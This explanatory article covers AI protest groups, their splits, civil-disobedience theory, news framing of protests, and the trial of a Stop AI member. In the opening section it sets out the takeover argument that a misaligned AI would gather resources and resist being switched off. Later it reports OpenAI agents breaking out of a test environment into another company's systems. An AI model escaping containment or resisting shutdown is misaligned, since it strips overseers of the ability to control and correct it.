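# Media coverage and public opinion of AI protest groups

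## AI protest groups and what separates them

AI protest groups are organisations that demonstrate against the companies building the most capable artificial intelligence systems, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The best known are PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023; PauseAI US, which has its own leadership; and Stop AI, which two activists founded in San Francisco in 2024. The groups disagree about what to ask for, whether to break the law and, lately, how harshly to speak of their opponents. Outsiders often confuse them, partly because their names are similar.

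The groups agree that advanced AI could kill everyone. The argument starts from AI companies' stated goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as capable as a person at most intellectual tasks, and from the worry that AGI would soon lead to superintelligence, which would far outdo people at nearly all of them. Training gives such a system goals, but nobody can reliably ensure that they are the ones its makers intended. A system that could out-plan its makers, and whose goals differed slightly from what they wanted, would have reason to gather resources and stop anyone from switching it off, even without malice. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) gives the standard illustration, philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a powerful machine whose only instruction is to make as many paperclips as possible, even if that means eliminating people.

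Protesters often cite authorities to support their case. Those interviewed by The San Francisco Standard (2025) pointed to Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google to warn about AI, and to a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed that statement. Protesters can fairly raise this in a debate, although signing one sentence about priorities doesn't commit anyone to a view of how large the risk is.

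Stop AI has gone much further. In a 2024 press release, it put the probability that AGI would cause human extinction above 99%, arguing that nobody can prove such a system safe. One of its organisers, in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), called this a "reasoning leap" and tried to fill the gap. The organiser argued that any system that runs for long enough accumulates failures. Machines also need conditions that are lethal to people, such as extreme temperatures, and the organiser argued that no control mechanism could prevent them from drifting towards those conditions for ever. A reader replied that only a fringe minority believes the 99% figure, even among experts who worry about AI. The reader had a point, because the inability to prove a machine safe is a reason not to build it but doesn't establish how likely it is to cause extinction.

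### PauseAI and PauseAI US

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) traces the name to an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, had published two months earlier. The institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder. The group held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.

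PauseAI demands a pause in the development of advanced general-purpose AI, eventually secured by a binding international treaty. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a 2026 fundraising appeal, two of its leaders, da Rui and Fournes, argue that superintelligence should wait until people know how to control it. A pause would provide that time, though they say PauseAI would back a better means if one turned up. They add that a politician may be convinced by a briefing on AI risk and still do nothing, because no voter has ever raised the matter and a fast-growing industry is pushing the other way. They say a member of the European Parliament told them much the same at their conference in Brussels. In their view, a demonstration shows politicians how many people care, so it should look respectable. PauseAI's code of conduct forbids violence and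 requires members to obey the law.

PauseAI is small, though it has grown quickly. Da Rui and Fournes put its total spending over three years at under $600,000, with a presence in more than 15 countries and enough money to last until October 2026. An undated PauseAI page lists more than 2,000 members of its online chat server and more than 100 volunteers. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reported that it had groups in 17 countries by October 2026. Volunteer sign-ups had doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They reached 681 in the week that an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone. Turnout at protests is stronger evidence of commitment than online sign-ups, which take little effort. About 300 people joined a London march in February 2026, which PauseAI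 called the largest AI safety protest up to then, and Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reported hundreds at a later one.

PauseAI US is separate from the international body. Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and used to work on wild animal welfare, founded it and runs it from Berkeley. It too wants a pause and keeps to the law. It also lobbies Congress. *AMA*, an older fundraising post by Elmore, says lobbying and protest both aim to show elected officials that countries can cooperate on not building AGI. The post budgeted $260,000 a year for salaries, a large sum compared with what the international body has spent.

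In 2026 PauseAI formally withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US. The two groups disagreed more about conduct than aims. Elmore publicly condemns individuals who work on AI, and commenters on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* quote a statement that treats attacks on people's character as incompatible with a commitment to nonviolence. Some commenters thought the break was overdue. Others found it absurd to count criticism of someone's character as a kind of violence, and thought that people who endanger everyone deserve some moral condemnation. So even campaigners who stay within the law disagree about whether to win AI developers over or shame them.

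### Stop AI and the split

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. Reichstadter already had a long record of civil disobedience, which included spending 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington in 2022 to protest the Supreme Court's decision on abortion.

In an undated proposal from its early period, Stop AI asked governments to ban AGI permanently and to destroy every existing general-purpose model at or above the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Governments would first outlaw any neural network trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, and eventually lower the limit to 10<sup>12</sup>, which is ten trillion times lower. Stop AI compared the lower limit to the power of Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but Watson's rating measures operations per second, while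 the limit applies to the total used in training. A laptop's graphics chip performs 10<sup>12</sup> operations in about a second, so the rule, read literally, would forbid nearly every neural network in use. Stop AI also wanted to ban all AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and to let the members of any profession vote to keep AI tools out of their work.

Stop AI's proposal contains two theories of how to win. Citing research on campaigns that overthrew governments, the group hoped to draw 3.5% of the population into peaceful protest, or about 12 million people in the United States. It also argued that a small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. The organiser who wrote about the 2024 barricade was more cautious, and described it as a way to be a thorn in OpenAI's side and attract attention. In either case, Stop AI promises that "we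 will never turn violent" and that it will condemn anyone who does.

Elmore told Goldman that she "kicked them out" because the two men wanted to break the law and PauseAI would not allow it. PauseAI US gave a fuller account in a November 2025 statement, which a forum post reproduces alongside WIRED's report of a threat against OpenAI's staff. According to the statement, Kirchner had been organising protests under the name "No AGI", and on 12 February 2024 he and PauseAI US held a legal protest together outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, under PauseAI US's rules. PauseAI US says Stop AI formed because PauseAI's leaders refused to let the two men chain themselves to OpenAI's doors and block the exit. If Kirchner was already organising under a separate name by then, "kicked out" may oversimplify the split.

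Reichstadter instead attributes the difference to the groups' demands. In *Day 16 Hunger Strike*, an interview during his 2025 fast outside Anthropic's headquarters, he said that Stop AI's founding principle was that superintelligence is "inherently too dangerous" ever to build, whereas PauseAI would allow it once someone could build it safely. The two accounts are compatible. Morgan writes that Reichstadter and Kirchner met through PauseAI and bonded over direct action, which supports Elmore's account of what prompted the split, and a person who thinks that no safe version will ever exist has less reason to be patient with lobbying. But a group's demand does not determine its tactics, since people could petition for a permanent ban or chain themselves to a door to demand a six-month pause.

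Stop AI has also been much ruder than PauseAI to the researchers and charities that work on AI safety. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes a Stop AI protester who climbed on stage at an effective altruism conference and called a speaker connected with Anthropic a murderer. The effective altruism movement supplies much of the money for AI safety research.

Neither founder still belongs to Stop AI. Morgan writes that Reichstadter left in August 2025 amid internal disputes, but Stop AI says it removed him. The group expelled Kirchner that November, saying he had assaulted a colleague and renounced nonviolence. By then Matthew Hall, whom members had elected as leader that autumn, had begun to soften the group's message. Organisers now talk about surveillance, job losses and autonomous weapons as well as extinction. By April 2026 five people were leading Stop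 AI jointly. It is far smaller than PauseAI, and its finances are unclear.

### Neighbouring campaigns

Many more people oppose AI for reasons that have little to do with extinction. Residents who fight a data centre usually object to what it would do to their electricity bills, water or peace and quiet. They win if the developer moves the building to another county, but this does not help PauseAI, because the company will train the same model there. Transformer mentions these local campaigns only briefly, as separate and growing opposition driven by environmental concerns. Da Rui and Fournes keep some distance from general anti-AI feeling, which they fear will distract their movement from its subject or associate it with people who tolerate violence.

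Campaigns against military AI have a different target. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that began in 2013, wants a treaty on weapons that select and attack people without meaningful human control. The race to AGI could continue unaffected even if such a treaty fully succeeded, and a pause on training new frontier models would not remove targeting software that armies already have.

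AI protest groups share people more than they share aims. Wynd Kaufmyn, one of Stop AI's organisers, met its founders at a pro-Palestinian protest outside an air force base. Pull the Plug, a British group with about 300 members, helped PauseAI organise the London march of February 2026. It wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should develop and, unlike PauseAI, it uses direct action. Its members have disrupted an industry dinner, shouting against both the chip maker Nvidia and Palantir, a software company with large defence contracts. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* treats this mixture of motives as both an opportunity and a difficulty for the protesters.

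### Frames, civil disobedience and extremism

When Transformer published its guide in November 2025, PauseAI supporters complained that it labelled them "anti-AI". They wrote that many of them like technology but oppose AGI. Transformer amended the article. The complaint was about framing. The communication scholar Robert Entman defined framing in 1993 as selecting some aspects of something and making them more prominent in a text to promote a particular definition of the problem, a diagnosis of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy, though a text need not do all four.

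Two news reports about people sitting in front of OpenAI's gate can both be accurate and still frame the protest differently. In one, the problem might be a technology that might kill everyone, the cause a race between companies, the judgement that the companies are reckless, and the remedy a ban. In the other, the problem might be staff who cannot get into their office, the cause a handful of frightened activists, the judgement that they are a nuisance or a menace, and the remedy arrest. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) uses "frame" more broadly, for the schemas with which people interpret the world, whether or not those schemas come from journalists. Drawing on millions of newspaper articles and social media posts, and on interviews with 57 AI professionals, it concludes that whether to slow AI down or speed it up is one of the main debates in which such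 frames compete. The protesters' dispute with the companies is therefore part of a wider debate that many people in the industry are also having.

The term "civil disobedience" also carries a judgement, because it associates a protest with Gandhi and Martin Luther King. John Rawls's standard account, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), defines it as a public, nonviolent, conscientious and political breach of law, usually aimed at changing a law or government policy. Protesters appeal to the majority's sense of justice and show respect for law in general by accepting the legal consequences. Stop AI's barricade of October 2024 fits this account well, because the group announced the date and place, planned a sit-in and expected arrest. The law it broke was not the one it wanted to change, but Rawls's account includes such indirect disobedience.

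Rawls adds conditions for such an act to be justified. The injustice must be substantial and clear, normal political appeals must have failed, and the protesters must consider what would happen if every group with an equally good claim did the same. Stop AI has the most trouble showing that the injustice is clear. Rawls had in mind injustices that anyone can see, such as the denial of the vote, whereas experts dispute whether AGI would be deadly at all. PauseAI is also still lobbying, which suggests that lawful means are not exhausted. However, Rawls grants that there may be no duty to try them first in extreme cases, and Stop AI thinks no case could be more extreme than this one.

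In *Conscience and Conviction* (2012), Kimberley Brownlee defines civil disobedience more broadly than Rawls does, as a deliberate breach of law, out of sincere and serious conviction, that communicates condemnation of a law or policy to an audience able to respond. She does not require advance publicity, willingness to accept punishment or strict nonviolence. Activists who secretly cut a data centre's power cable as a message to legislators and then hid from the police would fall outside Rawls's definition but might meet hers.

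"Extremist" is the most ambiguous of these words. It can mean that someone's beliefs are far from ordinary opinion, that their tactics go beyond what most people accept from protesters, or that they use or support violence. Stop AI's early proposal was extreme by almost any measure, and many people would call barricading an office an extreme tactic, but the group has consistently rejected violence. PauseAI's critics may find its demand extreme, but its tactics are very conventional. Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, had a more mainstream demand but more extreme tactics. It called for an end to new oil and gas licences, which was close to the Labour Party's policy when the party won the 2024 election, and courts sent some of the group's members to prison for planning to block a motorway.

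After someone tried to firebomb the home of OpenAI's chief executive in April 2026, Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that people who want to destroy technology by force are distinct from people who want regulation or a pause. The word "extremist" can also describe one person without describing the group. If Stop AI's account of Kirchner is right, he was an extremist in the violent sense in November 2025, and Stop AI expelled him for it.

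## How protests are selected and reported as news

Few people will see a protest outside an AI company in person, so most opinions of the protesters start with a news report. An editor decides whether to cover a protest, and a reporter then decides how to describe it. Both decisions can distort the data of researchers who count protests from newspaper archives. Earl, Martin and colleagues (2004), in *The Use of Newspaper Data in the Study of Collective Action*, call these distortions selection bias and description bias. They found that newspapers usually get the basic facts of a protest right, but that whether they cover it depends on the type of event, the issue and the newspaper.

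### What gets a small protest into the news

Most protests get no coverage. In *Images of protest*, McCarthy, McPhail and Smith compared police records of demonstrations in Washington in 1982 and 1991 with reports in two national newspapers and on three television networks. These outlets covered only a small fraction of the demonstrations. They were more likely to cover large demonstrations and those about something already in the news.

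AI protests are seldom large, so their news coverage depends on timing. Local News Matters (2026) covered a rally against OpenAI on 3 March 2026, after the company took a Pentagon contract during Anthropic's public quarrel with the department. The protesters feared that OpenAI's technology would be used in fully autonomous weapons. The reporter could explain this fear by quoting Dario Amodei, who had raised the same worry when he refused the Pentagon's request.

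On 17 September, a campaign called Stop the AI Race marched through San Francisco on the last day of Dreamforce, a software conference. The conference drew about 43,000 people, and its speakers included Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) put the number of protesters at about two dozen. A protest that small in California would not normally interest a pan-African news channel, but Africanews gave it a full report, *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026), which also mentioned OpenAI's recent disclosure of six cases of worrying behaviour by its models.

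Reporters often disagree about crowd size. *Photos* (Hunter, 2026) reported hundreds of protesters at the same campaign's march on 11 July. Hindustan Times put the number at over 200 in *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, while Financial Express put it at about 400 in *'Stop AI Race'* (2026). A twofold difference matters to groups that march to show politicians how many people care. The September march was far smaller than any of these estimates.

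A protest group without large numbers or a convenient conference can do something strange or alarming to get coverage. In *News Coverage and Social Protest*, the communication scholar Douglas McLeod (2007) describes the dilemma this creates. Protesters go unreported if they stay calm, but reporters will use any drama against them. The press in Minneapolis largely ignored an anti-pornography movement until demonstrators ransacked an adult bookshop, and then condemned them for it.

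In August 2026, protesters dressed as rogue AI agents, with balloons and hot pink vests, gathered at OpenAI's office in Bellevue, near Seattle. The New York Post called the protest "cringeworthy". GeekWire considered the national coverage a win because it drew attention to the protesters' concerns about data centres, energy use and the AI race. That assessment seems generous if readers remember only the costumes. However, journalists may care more about costumes than readers do, although the evidence for this comes from people who comment on news sites, who are an unusual group. Kleut and Milojević (2021), in *Framing Protest in Online News and Readers' Comments*, studied a month of protests in Serbia and found that two news sites often focused on slogans, props and theatrical acts, which commenters on the same sites ignored.

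Other people's actions can also make a group newsworthy. Fortune published Goldman's guide to PauseAI and Stop AI (2026) because someone had tried to firebomb Altman's house, an attack both groups condemned.

### The protest paradigm

Joseph Chan and Chin-Chuan Lee introduced the protest paradigm in 1984, in a study of how Hong Kong newspapers covered civil protests. They argued that mainstream media act as agents of social control, tending to uphold existing norms and support established institutions. The word "paradigm" comes from the philosophy of science. A later paper, *Shifting Journalistic Paradigms*, compares reporters to scientists who get a result that doesn't fit their existing view and would rather adjust that view than give it up.

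McLeod and his colleague James Hertog turned this into five devices that a researcher could look for in news coverage. They drew on earlier research and their own work on coverage of anarchist protests in Minneapolis.

Reporters first choose a frame. They commonly present a radical protest as a crime story, a riot or a carnival, and much less often as a debate with arguments on each side. The headline of a conservative legal blog's post about the September 2026 protests, *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026), uses the carnival frame.

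Reporters also rely on official sources, such as police spokesmen, who are easy to reach and give a story authority. Articles based on these sources tend to describe the protest from the point of view of the people it inconvenienced.

The third device is an appeal to public opinion. Articles about protests rarely include a poll. McLeod and Hertog, in *The manufacture of 'public opinion' by reporters*, showed that reporters suggest what the public thinks in other ways, by pointing out when protesters break laws or behave oddly, or by describing bystanders, whose reactions stand in for those of the wider public. McLeod recommends that reporters leave bystanders out, since most know little about the issue.

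McLeod and Hertog call the last two devices delegitimisation and demonisation. A reporter delegitimises a protest by leaving out its reasons, so that it looks pointless, or by declaring it a failure because the target did not give in immediately. A reporter demonises protesters by exaggerating the threat they pose, or by dwelling on blocked traffic and the cost of policing.

Reporters can write this way without disliking protesters. McLeod thinks they learn the pattern as they learn the job, and deadlines make it attractive, because a reporter with an hour to file can describe an arrest much more easily than an argument about machine goals. In Messenger's *Social protestors also face bias from media* (1994), he said that small differences in reporting often change how the public sees a group.

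### When coverage departs from the pattern

Kleut and Milojević point out that Chan and Lee already treated the protest paradigm as conditional, and most later researchers have studied when it applies. McLeod and Hertog proposed that coverage follows the paradigm more closely the more radical a group is. They measured radicalism by how much change a group wants and how far its tactics break social norms. PauseAI and Stop AI both want a great deal of change, but PauseAI uses mild tactics while Stop AI's tactics break social norms to a high degree. McLeod and Hertog's theory therefore predicts that Stop AI will get worse coverage than PauseAI.

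McLeod studied coverage of a movement whose aims and tactics were both moderate. On 1 May 2006 immigrants and their supporters marched in cities across the United States. He read everything the Los Angeles Times published about the marches over four days, which came to 33 news stories, columns and editorials, and nine letters. The coverage did not use the usual riot and freak-show frames. Reporters interviewed many marchers and, with no violence to describe, wrote about the size of the crowd. Some wrote stories about the surprisingly light traffic. Yet no article explained the immigration dispute in enough detail for a reader to form a view of the policy. McLeod attributes the friendly tone to the marchers' numbers and peacefulness, the many immigrants among the paper's potential readers, and employers who wanted the labour. These explanations are plausible, but one newspaper's coverage of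 one event is not enough to separate their effects.

For *Triggering the Protest Paradigm* (2014), Francis Lee had assistants code 1,767 articles about protests, published in four Hong Kong newspapers between 2001 and 2012. They recorded mentions of violence or disruption, the people quoted, and praise or criticism from outsiders. Only about 10% of the articles mentioned violence or disruption in the headline or opening paragraph. Such mentions were more common when protesters had used radical tactics, which Lee defined to include hunger strikes. Outsiders quoted in articles about these protests were also more critical. Coverage became somewhat more favorable over the twelve years.

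Lee also found that articles with a reply from the protest's target mentioned disruption more often, quoted more critical outsiders and gave protesters a smaller share of the sources. He suggests that a well-prepared target can shift coverage in its favor. The protesters' share was smaller partly because adding a company spokesman to a story necessarily lowers it, though these articles quoted slightly more protesters. Reporters may also try harder to get a reply when a protest has become disruptive. Still, the finding is in tension with McLeod's advice that reporters should always ask the target to respond. He argues that asking treats the protesters' charges as serious.

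Coverage also depends on a protest's cause. Kilgo and Harlow (2019), in *Protests, Media Coverage, and a Hierarchy of Social Struggle*, examined sixteen US newspapers and found that coverage varied with topic and region. In a 2020 essay published by Common Dreams, Kilgo wrote that reporters explored the grievances of the Women's March and of anti-Trump protesters, while protests against anti-Black racism and for indigenous rights got the least legitimising coverage. Outlets with different politics can also frame protests in opposite ways. In the Serbian case, whether a news site presented the protests as peaceful or violent, or as democratic or undemocratic, varied with its relations with the government.

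AI protesters have an advantage that these studies did not consider. The protest paradigm is based on the assumption that powerful people speak against the protest, but the heads of the AI companies have endorsed part of the protesters' case. A reporter who wants an authority to confirm that AI might be extremely dangerous can quote the head of the company they are protesting against.

### A checklist for reading an article

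The research suggests five things to look for in any report of a protest:

1. Whether the headline gives the act, the reason or both. Many people read nothing else, and an editor often writes it without the reporter.
2. Who speaks first. If it is a police officer, the story has probably begun as a crime story.
3. Which nouns and verbs describe the protesters. "Students" who "gathered" and "activists" who "stormed" may be the same people.
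4. How much space the demand gets, and whether the article states it correctly.
5. Whether an outside expert supports or disputes the protesters' claims. Without one, readers have little besides the placards to go on.

News reports can obscure what a protest group is demanding, so it helps to check them against the group's own words. In July 2026, Stop the AI Race asked the head of every major AI company to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if all the other major labs credibly did the same. Financial Express quoted this, but then wrote that the marchers wanted companies to restrict all new model training, and called them "AI-hating protestors". Hindustan Times opened with a demand to halt AI at its current level and only later explained that the campaign wants an international agreement, under which existing systems would stay in use. The condition matters because a company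 could make the promise today without having to pause unless its rivals did too. According to Financial Express, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had answered "I think so" in January when an interviewer raised a collective pause.

An article that favours the protesters on every item may still be poor journalism. In Lee's sample, about a quarter of the articles that quoted anyone quoted only protesters. These articles tended to be short, which suggests that the reporters had no time to call anyone else.

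Nobody appears to have published a content analysis of AI protest coverage that gathers articles by a fixed rule and codes them as Lee did. Reports of particular AI protests can therefore serve as examples of how a frame works, but not as evidence of how often reporters use it.

### The hunger strikes of 2025

On 1 September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes. A few days later, Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher who later led Stop the AI Race, began a fast outside Google DeepMind's London office, and Denys Sheremet travelled from Amsterdam to join him. Trazzi ended his fast after he fainted and two doctors advised him to eat.

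Headlines about the hunger strikes differed in whether they gave the strikers' reasons. Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025) put the reason before the act. Briefly's *At $183B San Francisco tech company, man's hunger strike enters second week*, which summarises an SFGATE report, gave the company's value and the act but not the reason. The San Francisco Standard said the strikers were "calling for an end to AI", which is wrong because neither man demanded an end to all uses of AI. Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives through AI development, to use its resources to negotiate an international halt to the race, and to have Amodei explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. Trazzi asked DeepMind to halt if other companies did too.

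The San Francisco Standard's article treated the strikers much more favorably than its headline did. It quoted Reichstadter first, called him an "activist", and included all three of his demands. To support his case, it cited Geoffrey Hinton and the extinction statement that Amodei signed. Anthropic had not responded publicly, so the article gave its side in one sentence about its emphasis on safety research, and nobody in the article disputed the risk. Futurism's *Defiance AI-o* quoted Reichstadter at length on why systems that exceed human abilities would be a new class of danger. Dazed (2025) interviewed the London strikers and reported that both had a background in AI, which made them something like expert sources for their own cause.

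This coverage is more favourable than Lee's results might suggest, since he classed hunger strikes as radical. But only 2.8% of his articles, roughly 50, involved a hunger strike, and he grouped hunger strikes with labour strikes, slow driving and the burning of objects. His average is therefore weak evidence of how the press covers hunger strikers who sit quietly. The strikers did not break windows, which reporters would have covered as a crime, and they were in the same place every day, so any reporter could find them. Anthropic's silence probably helped too, since it left the strikers to explain the dispute.

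Selection may also make the media's view of the fasts look more favourable than it was, because an editor who thought them silly could ignore them, leaving no article to examine. Dazed is a youth culture magazine and Futurism is a technology site that often criticises the industry, so neither was likely to mock the fasts.

The coverage was weakest on the protesters' argument. The San Francisco Standard reported what Reichstadter ate the night before his fast (chicken and pasta) and recounted his retelling of the story of Sodom and Gomorrah, in which God agrees to spare the city if it holds ten righteous people. It reported that eminent people fear extinction, but didn't explain how an AI system might cause it. McLeod had the same complaint about the Los Angeles Times, whose reporters humanized the marchers but didn't make the policy clear.

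### The subpoena served on Sam Altman

In November 2025 a member of the San Francisco public defender's office climbed onto a stage where Altman was appearing and served him with a subpoena. The defence wanted him to testify at the upcoming trial of Stop AI members for blocking OpenAI's doors.

Serving Altman with a subpoena was probably not a protest. Lawyers' staff serve subpoenas every day, and this one made the news only because it happened on stage. Transformer covered it in one sentence, which said that someone from the public defender's office "jumped on stage". That sentence came straight after the blockade and the hunger strike in a paragraph about what Stop AI is best known for. It is accurate, but a reader could easily think that an activist had rushed Altman.

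KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* quotes a Stop AI member crediting the blockades for the subpoena and saying that Altman would have to testify that he is "consciously endangering the existence of humanity". A subpoena can compel him to appear and answer questions, but not to make that admission. Measured against the checklist, KQED's headline mentions an arrest and a criminal trial without giving a reason for either, although "critic" is a milder word than most. The quotation gives the full reason, including the group's belief that it has a right to take nonviolent action against an imminent threat to life.

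### The occupation of OpenAI's Washington office

On 10 August 2026 more than 30 students occupied the lobby of the building that houses OpenAI's lobbying office in Washington. They unfurled a banner reading "Stop Stealing Our Future" and stayed for two hours, until police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry. The organisers included the Sunrise Movement, a climate group, and QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott OpenAI's chatbots that grew after the Pentagon contract.

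The headline of *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026), published the next day by Futurism, fits McLeod's list of devices because it has an arrest, a violent verb and no reason for the protest. The article itself is friendlier to the protesters. In it, the students "came together" to occupy the building, while the police "stormed the lobby" and stuffed people into vans. The subheading quotes Raya Gupta, a student organiser, saying her friends "chose to risk arrest to bring the fight to OpenAI". In the body, though, Wilkins cites a police report before any protester and lists the police stations where those arrested were taken before explaining what the students wanted.

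Common Dreams, a progressive news site, began with the industry's resistance to regulation and then wrote that students had "rallied", with several arrested for a "peaceful protest". It got its arrest figures from Sunrise, while Wilkins got his from the police. The two accounts agree that there were 13 arrests after about two hours, which fits what Earl and colleagues found about basic facts. They differ in their choice of verb and in what they report first. "Storming" suggests force, but neither account describes the students using any. "Rallied" is a little mild, because the students refused to leave a building.

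The students' reasons had little in common with those of PauseAI or Stop AI. Gupta spoke of jobs after college, clean drinking water and elections bought by technology companies, and did not mention extinction. Wilkins calls QuitGPT an "anti-AI organization", a label PauseAI's supporters had asked Transformer to remove. A reader who sees the label in both places could reasonably assume that PauseAI, which forbids its members to break the law, had been in that lobby too.

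## The blockade of OpenAI's office, as told in court and in the press

Police have arrested several members of Stop AI since 2024, but by the summer of 2026 only one of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, had stood trial in San Francisco. A prosecutor, a local reporter and news outlets as far away as India and Israel mostly agreed on what she did but gave very different impressions of her.

### The chained door

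OpenAI's offices on Third Street were closed on Saturday, 22 February 2025. KQED had a reporter at the scene. Sam Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that Stop AI was about to lock the company's doors, and he invited anyone in agreement to join "this act of civil disobedience". Guido Reichstadter put a steel chain through the front door's handles and locked it. He, Kaufmyn and others then sat down in front of the door.

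*Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins's 9 June 2026 statement announcing the verdict, describes the police response. OpenAI called 911 and asked for the protesters to be removed. Officers told the protesters that they were on private property but could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused. The officers gave them citations, which are written orders to appear in court, and someone cut the chain off the door.

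Later accounts disagree about the chain. Levy (2025) wrote in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, a local radio report, that three members had chained themselves to the doors to stop employees from going to work. In the Guardian's opening sentences, which appear in Note's *The first anti-AI protester to be jailed has a message*, Kaufmyn chains and locks the doors with other members. KQED's account is the most reliable because its reporter was there. In it, Reichstadter handles the chain and nobody is attached to anything. Levy's error matters because pollsters ask about protesters locking themselves to structures as a separate tactic.

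### The trial and the necessity defence

Prosecutors charged Kaufmyn with four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. The last charge, which sounds the most serious, does not require a riot. That section of California's penal code also covers anyone who stays at an unlawful assembly after a warning to leave, and two people meeting to do something illegal count as an unlawful assembly. None of the accounts describes anything like a riot outside OpenAI.

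Reichstadter and Kirchner faced charges too. All three readily admitted to KQED that they had obstructed OpenAI's business and said they were going to court to draw attention to their cause. Stop AI promised that the trial would be the first in history where a jury of ordinary people considered the threat of extinction. The court postponed the trial from November 2025 to December and then to January. Kirchner missed the November hearing, a judge issued a warrant for his arrest, and he disappeared.

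Kaufmyn eventually went on trial without either man. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reported that her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, would argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. Under California's standard jury instruction, a defendant must show that she acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm, had no adequate legal alternative, and did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided. She must also show that she believed her act was necessary, that a reasonable person in her position would have believed it too, and that she did not contribute substantially to the emergency.

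Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who has warned about AI for years, testified for Kaufmyn as an expert. His evidence could help to show that a reasonable person might fear advanced AI, but it could help much less with the other requirements. Kaufmyn had told KQED that she saw a credible risk of extinction within one to three years, but courts usually expect a more immediate danger, such as a house fire. Prosecutors could also point out that she still had lawful ways to oppose OpenAI, such as protesting on the sidewalk, and that locking a closed office on a Saturday had no obvious effect on the pace of the company's research.

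In December 2025 a court quashed the defence's subpoena of Sam Altman. Kaufmyn hoped to reissue it, but the reports of her conviction and sentence mention no testimony from him.

American courts have usually been unsympathetic to protesters who plead necessity. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court ruled that people cannot use this defence if they break one law to protest against a different law or policy. One of its reasons was that Congress can always change the policy, so protesters always have a legal alternative. The ruling does not bind California's state courts, which hear cases like Kaufmyn's.

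The judge, Michael Begert, seems to have let the jury consider necessity. David Krueger, an AI researcher who supports Kaufmyn, said afterwards that the jury had rejected her necessity defence, according to NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* ("First in the world", 2026) also reported that the jury was not persuaded that her fears justified breaking the law. A jury cannot reject a defence that the judge has kept from it, and an expert on AI would have had little to contribute if the only issue had been where the protesters sat.

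This evidence is indirect, however. People often say that a jury "rejected" an argument when they only mean that it convicted, and no news outlet seems to have reported Begert's ruling or what he told the jurors, so it is impossible to tell which requirement Kaufmyn failed to meet. The verdict isn't a finding that AI poses no threat of extinction, because jurors could have believed everything Russell told them and still thought that chaining a door would not remedy the threat.

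### The sentence

The jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts, and three of the convictions stood. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* quotes Mishaan saying that Begert dismissed the business-interference count "because of first amendment issues". Mishaan may have been referring to the exemption in that count's statute for people engaged in constitutionally protected activity.

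The court sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, and imposed fines and fees that she could work off with 128 hours of community service. She had faced up to a year in jail and had guessed she would get about 30 days. Mishaan explained that each day in jail would count as two, so Kaufmyn would serve seven.

She surrendered at the Hall of Justice on Friday 14 August, the day after her 69th birthday. Mishaan said the defence would challenge the stay-away order at the next hearing. No outlet seems to have reported the result or any appeal against the conviction.

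### Four accounts of one conviction

Jenkins's statement presents Kaufmyn as someone who turned down a reasonable offer. It describes the large padlock, the warning and the few feet to the sidewalk, but gives no reason for the protest. Jenkins mentions public safety three times in her quoted remarks without identifying anyone who was in danger.

CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* follows the statement closely and repeats its spelling mistake, describing a conviction for refusing to "disburse" (pay out money) rather than "disperse" at a riot. CBS News fairly attributed the account to prosecutors but included nothing from Kaufmyn or her lawyer. It also left out who had called the police, so OpenAI appears in the story only as the company whose office was blocked. Local News Matters' *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to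 OpenAI headquarters* (2026) corrected the spelling but wrote that she had refused to disperse "during a riot", which suggests that a riot took place, when the word comes from the name of the offence.

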